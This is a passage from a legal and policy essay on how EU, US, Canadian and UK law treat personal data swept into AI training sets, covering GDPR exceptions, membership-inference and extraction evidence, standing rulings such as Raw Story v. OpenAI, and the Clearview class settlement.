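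Clearview can't use either version of the argument. An ordinary photograph of a face is not normally special category data, but measurements that identify the person are. Clearview makes those measurements deliberately, and its product depends on them. The regulators' rulings against it therefore have little bearing on a developer whose text happens to mention an illness. They are more relevant to anyone who computes face vectors from an image dataset.

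### The exception for leftover data

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would settle the matter by adding an exception, point (k), to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working document for the member states' negotiators, sets out the conditions.

The developer must first take technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still finds such data in its datasets or model, it must remove the data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the developer must instead prevent the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. According to the accompanying explanation, a developer cannot use the exception if it needs the sensitive data for its purpose. These steps are close to what Japan's regulator told OpenAI to do in 2023.

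This would write a limited form of the "we targeted no one" defence into the GDPR. A general-purpose AI developer that found the sisters' illnesses in its crawl could rely on the exception if it had tried to keep such data out. A company that collected cancer forums to train a medical chatbot could not, because it would have set out to collect health data. The exception would exclude Clearview for the same reason.

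The exception also requires more than the Cologne judges did. Its duties would apply from the start, so neither sister would need to know about the training or make a request. That is a considerable improvement for people who appear in other people's posts.

However, the duty to remove data arises when the developer "identifies" it, so a developer that doesn't look will have very little to remove. The duty to take measures beforehand should prevent this, but the proposal does not specify how good a filter has to be. A filter that catches diagnoses but misses the name of a man's husband might or might not be enough. The EU's data protection authorities gave their joint opinion in February 2026. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, includes what appears to be a summary of that opinion, with a call for clarity on the exception's scope.

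Supporters think developers need the exception in some form. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting it together with the provision on legitimate interests. Without the exception, a developer with a secure legal ground for using ordinary data would still face the ban on using the sensitive data mixed in with it.

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a narrow exception for sensitive data in training sets. The data may be there only incidentally and as a residue, and the developer may not collect it on purpose. The developer must delete any it finds or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. If the negotiators keep it, "technically impossible" would be a stricter test than the Commission's "disproportionate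 effort", because developers can usually retrain a model without the data, though at great expense.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, lists Germany among its supporters. Either way, Germany's complaints in the negotiations had little to do with sensitive data. It wanted an assessment of the effects on business, better protection for trade secrets and lighter duties for many companies. Spain's objection was more relevant, because it wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data, and to anonymise it, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

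noyb directs most of its criticism at the companion article on legitimate interests, which it calls a "digital expropriation" without material safeguards. That overstates the effect on sensitive data, for which the member states' text does contain specific duties.

The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. It expects to settle one in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that. An early draft from its members would have strengthened privacy protections and reversed some of the Commission's relaxations, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. The two members in charge of the file disagree about its whole direction: Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation. In October they were working through more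 than 1,500 amendments, Ströbele Romero reports.

The EU's amendments to its AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, already include a separate legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers only developers who use the data deliberately for that purpose, not those whose crawlers collected details of people's illnesses by chance. Article 9 of the GDPR still applies to accidental collection, and it hasn't changed since the sisters' thread went online. The closest thing to a ruling in the developer's favour is the preliminary one from Cologne.

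## Finding one person in a training set

Most of the rights discussed so far depend on a person making a request. The developer can reply that it holds text from billions of pages and no index of people, so it can't tell whether her data is there. If a regulator or court accepts that reply, she can't see her data or have it deleted, and a claim for damages fails before anyone considers whether she was harmed.

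The strength of the "we targeted no one" defence depends on who is looking for a person's data. An outsider with only the finished model can rarely show that a particular page was in the training set, but the developer can usually search the text it copied if it kept a copy.

### When a controller says it can't identify anyone

A developer that has no list of people to notify can cite Article 11 of the GDPR, which also affects how it must handle requests from individuals. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 11 GDPR Processing which does not require identification*, if a controller can demonstrate that it is not in a position to identify the person, it must tell her so if possible, and Articles 15 to 20 do not apply. Those articles contain the rights to see, correct, erase and transfer personal data.

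The exemption applies only if the controller demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, and the rights return if she supplies information that identifies her. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification* criticises controllers for misreading the article as a general ground for refusing requests. It cites Recital 57, under which a controller should not refuse extra information offered by a person in support of her rights. The right to object, which matters most when a developer relies on legitimate interests, is in Article 21, so Article 11 does not remove it.

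The Lyon blogger can give the developer her name, her email address and the URL of the post about the boat. Searching stored text for an email address is routine. She can also prove who she is by writing from that address. A developer that still has the text would struggle to show that it can't find her.

Her brother is in a worse position because a search for his name might return forty people, and he could use the village and the boat to narrow the results only if he knew about the post. Article 11 therefore most harms people who don't know what is online about them, and the untargeted crawl collects their data along with everyone else's.

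### Data that identifies people only to some holders

A developer might argue instead that the data is not personal when the developer holds it. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered a similar argument in *EDPS v. SRB* in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to link them to the people who wrote them. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive comments.

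The CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people in it, while still being personal data for the sender. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, describes this as a relative approach to data protection law.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling to a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts alone don't identify anyone, so whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could find out. A recipient that works on the sender's behalf, such as an agency analysing a shop's customer records for the shop, must treat the records as personal data whenever the sender can identify the people in them.

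A developer could try to use this ruling if it bought a web dataset in which the supplier had replaced all the names. But unlike hospital records, the original web text is often still online. Anyone can paste a distinctive sentence about a fishing boat into a search engine and find the blogger who wrote it. The developer would need to show that identifying someone this way was not reasonably likely, which is difficult if its own chatbot can search the web.

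The ruling is even less helpful to a company that does its own crawling, because the company collects the blogger's post with her name on it. The Court also held that the Board's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them when it collected their comments, so a developer that masks names later probably can't use the masking to excuse its earlier failure to inform people. The developer could still argue that notifying each person would take disproportionate effort. That exemption was not available to the Board in the same way, because it had collected the comments from the people themselves.

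The judges also held that a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it, and that the regulator did not need to examine the opinion's content, purpose or effect to establish this. A forum post criticising a film is therefore information about its author, if somebody can identify the author. This means a crawl has more data subjects than a search for biographical facts would suggest.

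### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If the developer has deleted the crawl and kept only the model, the person's rights depend on whether the model itself contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, argued that language models never contain personal data.

The HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that the numbers in a trained model represent patterns of language and do not relate to any individual. Software might split the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts the model's numbers so that "ller" is likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts and "he" in others (forming *Mühe*, German for "effort"), without creating an entry for Mia Müller.

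On this view, people can ask a company to disclose, correct or erase personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no rights over the model. A company can also lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully. The HmbBfDI accepted that training must still comply with data protection law.

The EDPB (2024) took a different view in its opinion on AI models that December. It reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information encoded as numbers can still be about a person. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every data subject: that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that the model could reveal it in response to queries. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should therefore expect more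 testing of a public model than of one available only to a company's staff.

The HmbBfDI's point about tokens would also apply to a medical record in an ordinary text file, which a computer stores as numbers too, and nobody thinks that makes the record anonymous. The HmbBfDI replies that no key can restore a whole training set from a model the way a key restores an encrypted file. That is true, but the blogger only cares about her own paragraph, and researchers have sometimes recovered individual passages exactly.

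The HmbBfDI's argument about effort is better. The Court of Justice had earlier excluded methods of identification that are illegal or disproportionately laborious. According to the HmbBfDI, extracting training text takes considerable expertise and may break German law, and confirming the result requires access to training data that developers rarely publish. This argument would weaken if extraction became easier, so it is a poor basis for saying that no language model contains personal data.

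Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies someone, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely its users are to enter that prompt. This is close to the relative approach in *EDPS v. SRB*, but it would mean the blogger had rights against one company using a model and none against another using the same model.

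The EDPB's position helps her more, because a developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documents and tests. She still can't learn from that position whether the model contains anything about her.

### Testing a model from outside

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. Training on a passage slightly increases the probability that the model assigns to it. A high probability is weak evidence by itself, because a model also assigns high probabilities to clichés. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's probability for the passage with those from reference models, which are similar but were trained without it.

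Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried this on an unusually large scale, training more than 4,000 reference models. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. For models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained in the usual way with one pass over the data, they got AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699.

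Some earlier studies reported figures of about 0.8. They typically compared text published before a model's training cut-off with text published after it, and software can often tell the two apart by topic or style without examining the model. A court should be wary of an expert who relies on those figures.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided the problem by choosing at random which documents to insert. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair into a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2. Their reference, a better comparison than any claimant would have, was Ai2's own version of the model, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the replaced passages.

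Even so, the test rarely identified a document that the model had trained on only once. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, it identified 3.8% of those in the training data. An improved score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no method identified more than 1.6%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

When the team set a separate threshold for each source, the basic test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The higher figure is weak encouragement for the two sisters in the forum thread, because these thresholds depended on few documents and required outside posts from the same site as well as the near-perfect reference. Averaged across all sources, the rate was 16.5% with that reference and 2.8% with an earlier published version of the model, which a claimant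 could actually obtain.

Similar documents also cause false alarms. When the team trained a model on some scientific papers, it assigned a higher probability to other papers the team had held out. This increase was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper. A model trained on many blogs about restoring boats might likewise assign a high probability to the blogger's post without having trained on it.

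Tests work much better on fine-tuned models, which have had further training on a smaller dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a test that identified 66.3% of training examples at the same 1% false-positive rate, using GPT-2, an old model, and a set of Wikipedia articles. Such a test may help someone show that a company used their private chats for fine-tuning, as Scatter Lab's customers might have wanted to do. We can infer little from this result about detecting one page in a general crawl.

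### What a positive result is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test catches 10% of the records in a training set and wrongly flags 1% of those outside it. Ten thousand people take the test, and each has a 5% chance of being in the set. About 500 of them are in it, and the test flags 50. It also flags 95 of the other 9,500. The chance that a flagged person is really in the set is therefore:

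0.10 × 0.05 ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

That is a large increase from 5%, but it would not satisfy a court that has to decide what is more likely than not. A negative result lowers the chance only from 5% to about 4.6%, so a developer couldn't use one to show that it never had her data.

The reliability of a flag depends heavily on how likely the document was to be in the training data in the first place. Banaei and colleagues calculated that, with their basic test, a flagged document would be a training document 0.8% of the time if one candidate in 500 was in the training data, 17% if one in 20 was, and 79% if half were. A claimant may therefore strengthen her case more with ordinary evidence that her page was likely to have been included than with a better test.

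Common Crawl's index lists the addresses of the pages in each crawl, so it is one place to look. Finding a page there does not show that a developer used it. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, had about a quarter as many documents after removing duplicates as after selecting English pages. If someone who blogs in English took that as a rough 25% starting chance that a page of theirs was used, a positive result from the invented test would raise the chance to about 77%.

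Somebody with many pages can also test them together. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 pairs, each an inserted document and its matched partner, were enough to detect the insertion about 80% of the time. With the earlier published version as the reference, the test required 87 pairs. A newspaper could supply that many articles and a prolific blogger might manage it, but the blogger's brother, who appears in one post, could not.

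### Repeated records and recovered text

Repetition makes a record much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers into the training data several times. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These figures are rough because each group contained only about 100 pairs. Hayes and colleagues found a similar pattern: training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

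Developers remove duplicates before training, which makes this kind of detection harder. They miss some copies, and edited copies make it unclear what the test should look for. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly modified text can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. A test might correctly find that the sisters' exact thread was not in the training set, even though another site's summary of their illnesses was.

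The model's own output can be more convincing evidence. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Each passage came from a single document in the training data. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT. The HmbBfDI objects that the reported $200 cost of their queries leaves out the researchers' time and expertise and the nine terabytes of data they used to check the results.

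These experiments contradict OpenAI's claim that its models keep no copies of their training data, at least as a general statement. But the recovered passages were a tiny part of that data, so nobody can assume that a model will repeat her page.

Repeated text is generally easier to recover, but a rare detail in a model's output is better evidence that the model was trained on it. A model could produce "Mia Müller has lied" by chance because both the name and the sentence are ordinary, but it is very unlikely to guess a private person's full phone number. The claimant would still have to rule out a live web search, which was the more likely source of the ANI articles that ChatGPT reproduced in India.

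A model that does not repeat her text may still have been trained on it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a record with membership inference and how easily they could extract it. A developer that tests only for repeated text may miss other traces, and the EDPB's 2024 opinion accordingly lists tests for both membership inference and extraction.

### Clearview's claim that it could not comply

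The Court of Appeal for British Columbia noted that Clearview did not explain why it could not repeat its Illinois measures in the province. Even if so few of its images contained location data that the measures would miss most people, that would not show that Clearview could do nothing. The company had already accepted imperfect measures in Illinois.

Clearview challenged the commissioner's "best efforts" order partly because it protected "individuals" in British Columbia instead of "residents". The objection has some merit, since "individuals" would include a tourist photographed during a weekend in Vancouver. Justice Iyer nonetheless upheld the wording. She noted that such orders are routine in privacy cases because they can fit an organisation's circumstances, and that the Supreme Court of Canada had approved similar language for its flexibility in a constitutional case.

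She also relied on Clearview's failure to explain itself. When a company says it cannot comply, it makes sense to have the company satisfy the regulator about what it can do, because only the company knows its own system. A fixed list of measures might have asked for too much, or let Clearview stop at the few images with location data.

Clearview also conflated two tasks in its claim. Finding every British Columbian in a database of billions of faces is hard, but finding one who sends in her photograph is the service Clearview sells. The company would have a very poor argument under Article 11 against anyone willing to provide a picture, although it seems unfair that people must give it a picture of their face to have their face removed.

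A language-model developer can't search its training data by face, but the same distinction applies. It may truthfully say that it can't pick out everyone in France and still be able to find one email address.

### Deleting someone from a trained model

Developers can't easily remove the blogger's post from a trained model because, according to the HmbBfDI, nobody can adjust the relevant parameters individually without risking the model's overall performance.

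Further training weakens the traces but doesn't reliably erase them. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. The team then trained the model into a chat assistant, and 89% of the average effect remained. Developers therefore can't assume that this later training removes anyone's data.

Retraining without the post would work, but it is very expensive for one request. Most developers would prefer an output filter that stops the chatbot from repeating the information. However, the developer may have to keep the blogger's name on a list to block it, and the filter may also block other people with that name. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, the filter gives no protection because users can run the model without it.

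The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on scraping favour a combination of these methods for sensitive data. Developers should delete such data from datasets as soon as they find it, or when a request plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive. They should then filter outputs and, in the longer term, consider machine unlearning, a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular training data. The EDPB says unlearning could replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion, so the board evidently does not think developers can rely on unlearning yet.

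A regulator can avoid having to find one person's data by ordering a company to delete a whole dataset or model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The EDPB says that European regulators may also order a company to delete an unlawfully used dataset, or the model trained on it, if that is proportionate. A regulator seems unlikely to destroy a chatbot with millions of users because of one person's post. Such an order is more plausible where the whole collection was unlawful, and in that case nobody has to prove that their own record was in it.

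### Published summaries of training data

Two recent laws require developers to disclose some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025 and requires a public summary of the content used for training. Under the European Commission's template, large developers list the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, including their sources and whether they contain personal information.

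Neither law lets an individual find her own data. The EU summary might list blogspot.com, from which any one of its many bloggers would learn very little, and it would probably leave out a small site with its own domain. California's disclosure need not identify individual pages. It also uses the definition of personal information in the state's main privacy law, which excludes most of what people publish openly. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a dataset contains no personal information even if it includes the blogger's post, name and email address.

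The summaries may still help her indirectly. If a developer lists the site where she wrote, she has a better reason to make a request, and any statistical test starts from a higher probability that her writing was included. The searchable list of web addresses that the EDPB recommends would be much more useful, especially if it included collection dates, as the EDPB suggests.

Her brother would need to search by name, since he doesn't know the address. But a developer that let the public search its training data by name would have built a tool for looking people up, which developers say they don't do. It could avoid this by running the search privately for people who prove who they are, which would cost far less than the crawl did.

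## Proving harm from one record among billions

A person who proves that a developer trained a model on her page may still have to show that the training hurt her. Developers can argue that a model learns from so much text that no single record changes it noticeably, so nobody can trace an injury to the use of her page.

The arithmetic favours the developer because one record is a tiny share of the training data. Suppose the Lyon blogger's post about the boat is 500 tokens long and the developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. Her post is then one part in 20 billion. If the developer earned $10 billion from the model and shared all of it out in proportion to text length, she would get 50 cents.

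A developer can even prove a version of the argument, using a training method called differential privacy. The method caps the effect of each record on the model's parameters and adds random noise. Suppose D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, M is the training process, and S is any set of models that it might produce. The guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including the blogger's post can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, leaving δ aside. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained this way with an ε of 2, which allows one record to make an outcome up to about 7.4 times as likely. It performed similarly to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covered each short stretch of text rather than each person,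 so it was weaker for someone mentioned on fifty pages than for someone mentioned on one. Developers of large chatbots don't generally train them this way, so their claim that one record makes no difference is based on the average effect of a record.

A record's average contribution to a model is weak evidence of injury, because it measures how much the record helped the model, not what happened to the claimant. If a chatbot gives a stranger her phone number, it doesn't help her that the model would have been just as good without it. Carlini and colleagues recovered passages from GPT-2 that each came from a single document among millions.

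Another problem with the dilution argument is that a developer could repeat it for every record and conclude that it owes nothing to anyone, even though it could not have built the model without the records. Similarly, a bank clerk who takes a penny from each of 10 million accounts has £100,000, though no customer will miss the penny. The comparison is imperfect because the clerk's customers lose their pennies, while the blogger still has her post. But it shows why the dilution argument is less of an obstacle for a regulator, who can look at the whole collection, than for a court deciding one person's claim for damages.

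### Standing after TransUnion

In US federal courts, the argument first comes up under standing, which requires a claimant to show a concrete injury traceable to the defendant. The injury must be particular to the claimant and either actual or imminent, and a court must be able to remedy it.

The leading case is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had put alerts on the files of 8,185 people, wrongly suggesting that they might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent 1,853 of these people's reports to businesses. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only those 1,853 people could claim damages for the inaccurate alerts, because nobody outside the company had seen the others' files. The majority compared an unsent file to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

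Congress can create a new right, but under *TransUnion* a breach of that right isn't enough for a federal lawsuit. The claimant's injury must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information. A post in a training set looks a lot like the unsent letter that the Court said harms no one, at least until the model reproduces the post.

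Five months before that ruling, the Seventh Circuit had decided *Thornley v. Clearview AI*. Melissa Thornley had sued Clearview in an Illinois state court for profiting from people's biometric data, and Clearview had moved the case to federal court. To keep it there, Clearview had to establish that Thornley had standing, so it argued that she had a concrete injury, while her side argued that she did not. Her lawyers had limited the class to people who had suffered nothing beyond the breach of the statute. The Seventh Circuit agreed with her and sent the case back to state court.

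The size of the database played no real part in that decision, but the case does show that a lack of standing bars a claim only from federal court. State courts set their own rules, and the Illinois Supreme Court had held in 2019 that a claimant under the state's biometric privacy act need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. A collector that persuades a federal judge that nobody was hurt may therefore still have to defend the same claim in state court.

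### Raw Story's case against OpenAI

The size of the training set mattered in a case brought by two news publishers, Raw Story and AlterNet. They sued OpenAI in New York in February 2024 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or an article's title, in ways that help or hide infringement. They alleged that OpenAI had removed these details from thousands of their articles before training ChatGPT.

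In *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.*, McMahon (2024) dismissed the case for lack of standing. On damages, she held that removing copyright information from the publishers' articles had no historical counterpart as an injury if nobody had passed on the altered articles, and that the publishers had not alleged any actual adverse effect. The publishers had also asked for an order removing the articles from OpenAI's training sets, because ChatGPT might reproduce them. McMahon wrote that "given the quantity of information contained in the repository", the likelihood of ChatGPT doing so "seems remote".

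That is the dilution argument in a judge's words, and it is too hasty. The chance that one answer copies one article may be tiny, but ChatGPT gives a great many answers and the two publishers had more than 400,000 articles between them. The risk also depends heavily on how often a passage is repeated in the training data, which can't be inferred from the data's total size. Still, the publishers had no example of ChatGPT reproducing one of their articles and gave her only outside statistics about plagiarism by an earlier version.

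Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same court, however, let a similar claim by The Intercept proceed. He compared the injury to the harm to property that copyright law has long recognised, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025). The New York Times answered the dilution argument by showing examples of the output. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) pointed to more than 100 pages of these examples, attached to the newspaper's complaint, when it refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright. Raw Story and AlterNet later asked for reconsideration, complaining that every other set of claimants in the combined litigation had survived OpenAI's challenges to standing on claims like theirs.

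On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit revived the case, holding by two votes to one that the publishers had plausibly alleged an injury and should have the chance to amend their complaint. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own lawsuit, explains that the court looked at how the details were removed. OpenAI allegedly extracted the text of each article, which meant making an unauthorised copy, and copying is a traditional form of infringement. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, adds that Judge Richard Wesley, writing for the majority, left "for another day" whether removing the details is an injury in itself.

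Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if the author and title had stayed attached. His objection is reasonable, since the statute they sued under is about those details. But the majority's approach leaves OpenAI little room to argue at this stage that one article was too small a part of the data to matter. OpenAI copied each article regardless of how many others it copied, and a claimant who can identify the copy doesn't need to show any effect on the model.

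This helps people who own what the crawler took. The Lyon blogger might be able to describe her injury in the same way, because she owns the copyright in her post. Her brother has no copyright in it, so he would have to rely on a privacy claim.

The ruling also undercuts advice that defence lawyers were giving in the spring. In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026) call standing a "powerful and underused" way to end scraping cases early. All three work at Gibson Dunn, a firm that acts for defendants. They were writing about a different part of the same Act, which forbids bypassing paywalls and other access controls. They took McMahon's dismissal as an early sign of how courts would treat claims under that part. Their argument may still work against a claimant who complains only about access, but if a crawler bypassed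 a paywall to reach the claimant's pages, the claimant can usually say that it copied them too.

They openly say that raising standing early is tactically useful because it can end the case before "costly and intrusive technical discovery". Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, is often the only way for a claimant to find out what a developer did with her data. She may therefore lose because she can't prove an injury that only the developer's records could have shown.

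### Privacy claims in 2026

Privacy claimants have had a harder time than publishers because data protection statutes often protect people against harms that earlier courts never considered. In a law journal note on *TransUnion*, Hua (2026) observes that privacy statutes have often created "new and amorphous injuries", which the comparison with historical harms may exclude.

Several claimants failed this test in 2026. In May a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed Torres's suit against the ticket seller SeatGeek over data it had collected from him. He had visited the website without creating an account, buying anything or typing a search (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Four days later, in *Smidga v. Spirit Airlines*, the Third Circuit rejected a claim about software that records what visitors do on a website. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *Third Circuit Affirms Dismissal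 Of Session Replay Code Class Action* that collecting anonymised information was not a concrete injury.

Courts did not obviously treat AI products differently. In July a California judge dismissed a complaint that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant without users' consent, because the claimants had not shown an injury, though they may amend the complaint (Mealey's, *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026)). Mealey's *Web Users Ask Judge To Reconsider Dismissal Of Class Action Suit* (2026) describes a similar result in New York, where the claimants said an AI marketing platform had collected and made money from their email addresses and browser details. They planned to ask the judge to reconsider.

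However, a claim over smart televisions survived. According to Law360's *Smart TV Viewer Data Class Action Narrowed, But Privacy Claims Proceed* (2026), a Californian judge accepted that a data company may have injured viewers by collecting and selling their identifiable viewing histories and building profiles of them. This conduct resembles Clearview's business more than a language-model developer's. A developer that sorts documents and never assembles a file on anyone has a better defence on standing, so the claim to have targeted no one has some value here.

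*The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts two privacy cases. In *Ambriz v. Google*, Google's technical ability to train AI on recordings of customers' calls was enough for a claim under California's wiretapping law, whether or not it did so. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Ninth Circuit required proof of actual harm from routine website tracking and found none. The article calls the two standards incompatible. They may be easier to reconcile than that, because *Ambriz* concerned what a state statute forbids and *Popa* concerned who may sue in federal court. A claimant could still satisfy *Ambriz* but fail under *Popa*.

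The blogger's brother would have difficulty proving harm because his name, his village and the summer on the boat were already on a public web page. Copying them discloses nothing new and isn't much like breaking into his private life. He would have a much stronger case if a chatbot told people something false about him, because courts have recognised damage to reputation for centuries.

### The 23% stake in Clearview

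Claimants who establish standing still have to obtain compensation for a very small injury. The class action against Clearview is the most elaborate attempt so far. The Seventh Circuit's opinion of 13 July, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), recounts most of it.

The case combined eleven lawsuits filed after The New York Times reported on Clearview in January 2020. The nationwide class consisted of everyone in the United States whose biometric data was or had been in Clearview's database. Residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia also formed subclasses, which could sue under their own states' laws. Everyone else could only claim that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself and request a court declaration.

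Settlement talks in 2022 failed because Clearview couldn't afford a large payment. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. According to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, money from investors and government contracts had dried up during the litigation, and several secured creditors would have been paid before the class in a bankruptcy. The class's potential damages far exceeded the company's value. Illinois has about 12.7 million residents, so if Clearview had images of all their faces, damages would total about $12.7 billion even at $1,000 per person, the lowest fixed sum in the state's statute.

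In 2023 the two sides agreed that if Clearview went public, merged or was sold, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake as of September 2023. Later investments could dilute that stake just as they diluted the founders' shares. A court-appointed settlement master, another retired judge, could instead sell the stake or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The trial judge put the stake at about $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of $225 million for the company.

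Each member of the Illinois subclass would receive ten shares of this money. Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians would receive five, and everyone else one. Nobody has said how many Americans are in the database, but suppose it holds all 340 million or so and they all claim. Illinois residents would get about 71 cents each, residents of the other three states 36 cents, and everyone else 7 cents, before lawyers' fees. If one person in a hundred claimed and those claimants shared the whole sum, the payments would be about $71, $36 and $7.

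All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the settlement. The lead lawyers replaced them with four others, and the trial judge approved it on 20 March 2025 despite sixteen objections and a brief from a group of state attorneys general. The states, led by officials of both parties, supported the objectors again on appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports their view that the deal was unfair unless it stopped Clearview from using class members' data, or at least let everyone in the country opt out. Public Citizen, which represented the two objectors who appealed, argued that the deal in effect made class members endorse the activity they had sued over, and might pay them nothing. Wainer writes in *Take It at Face Value* that Clearview's success depends on the same harms that are in the lawsuit.

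The appeal judges rejected these objections. They reasoned that Clearview would not have agreed to give up its business, and that the alternative to an uncertain payment was probably a bankrupt company. They called the nationwide claim "speculative", partly because Clearview had taken only photographs that were already public. They thought legislators should decide whether such a business should exist.

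They vacated the approval for a different reason. Every representative who supported the deal belonged to one of the favoured states, and no lawyer had acted only for the people who would get one share. Hamilton accepted that Illinois residents probably had the best claims, but without someone to bargain for the rest, the court could not tell whether a ten-to-one ratio was fair. Hamilton also called the replacement of all eight representatives a potential red flag, and told the trial judge to find out what the revenue option was worth before approving anything similar.

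Clearview did the same thing to every face, so the ratio of ten to five to one reflects how well the law protects people where they live, not how much they were harmed. The case also shows that a mass claim can be too large for the company to pay while giving each person too little to matter. A woman in Ohio might well prefer having her face deleted to receiving 7 cents, but under the settlement she would have given up her claims and stayed in the database. A large AI company could pay in cash, so the size of the total would be a less serious problem. The small payments would be just as bad, since few people will spend an evening on a form for a few dollars.

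### Mass claims in the United Kingdom

English courts have no general equivalent of the American class action for damages. But a claimant can represent everyone who has "the same interest" in a claim without asking them. In *Lloyd v. Google*, the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd tried to represent more than 4 million iPhone users this way. He said Google had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012 by getting round a privacy setting. His side suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

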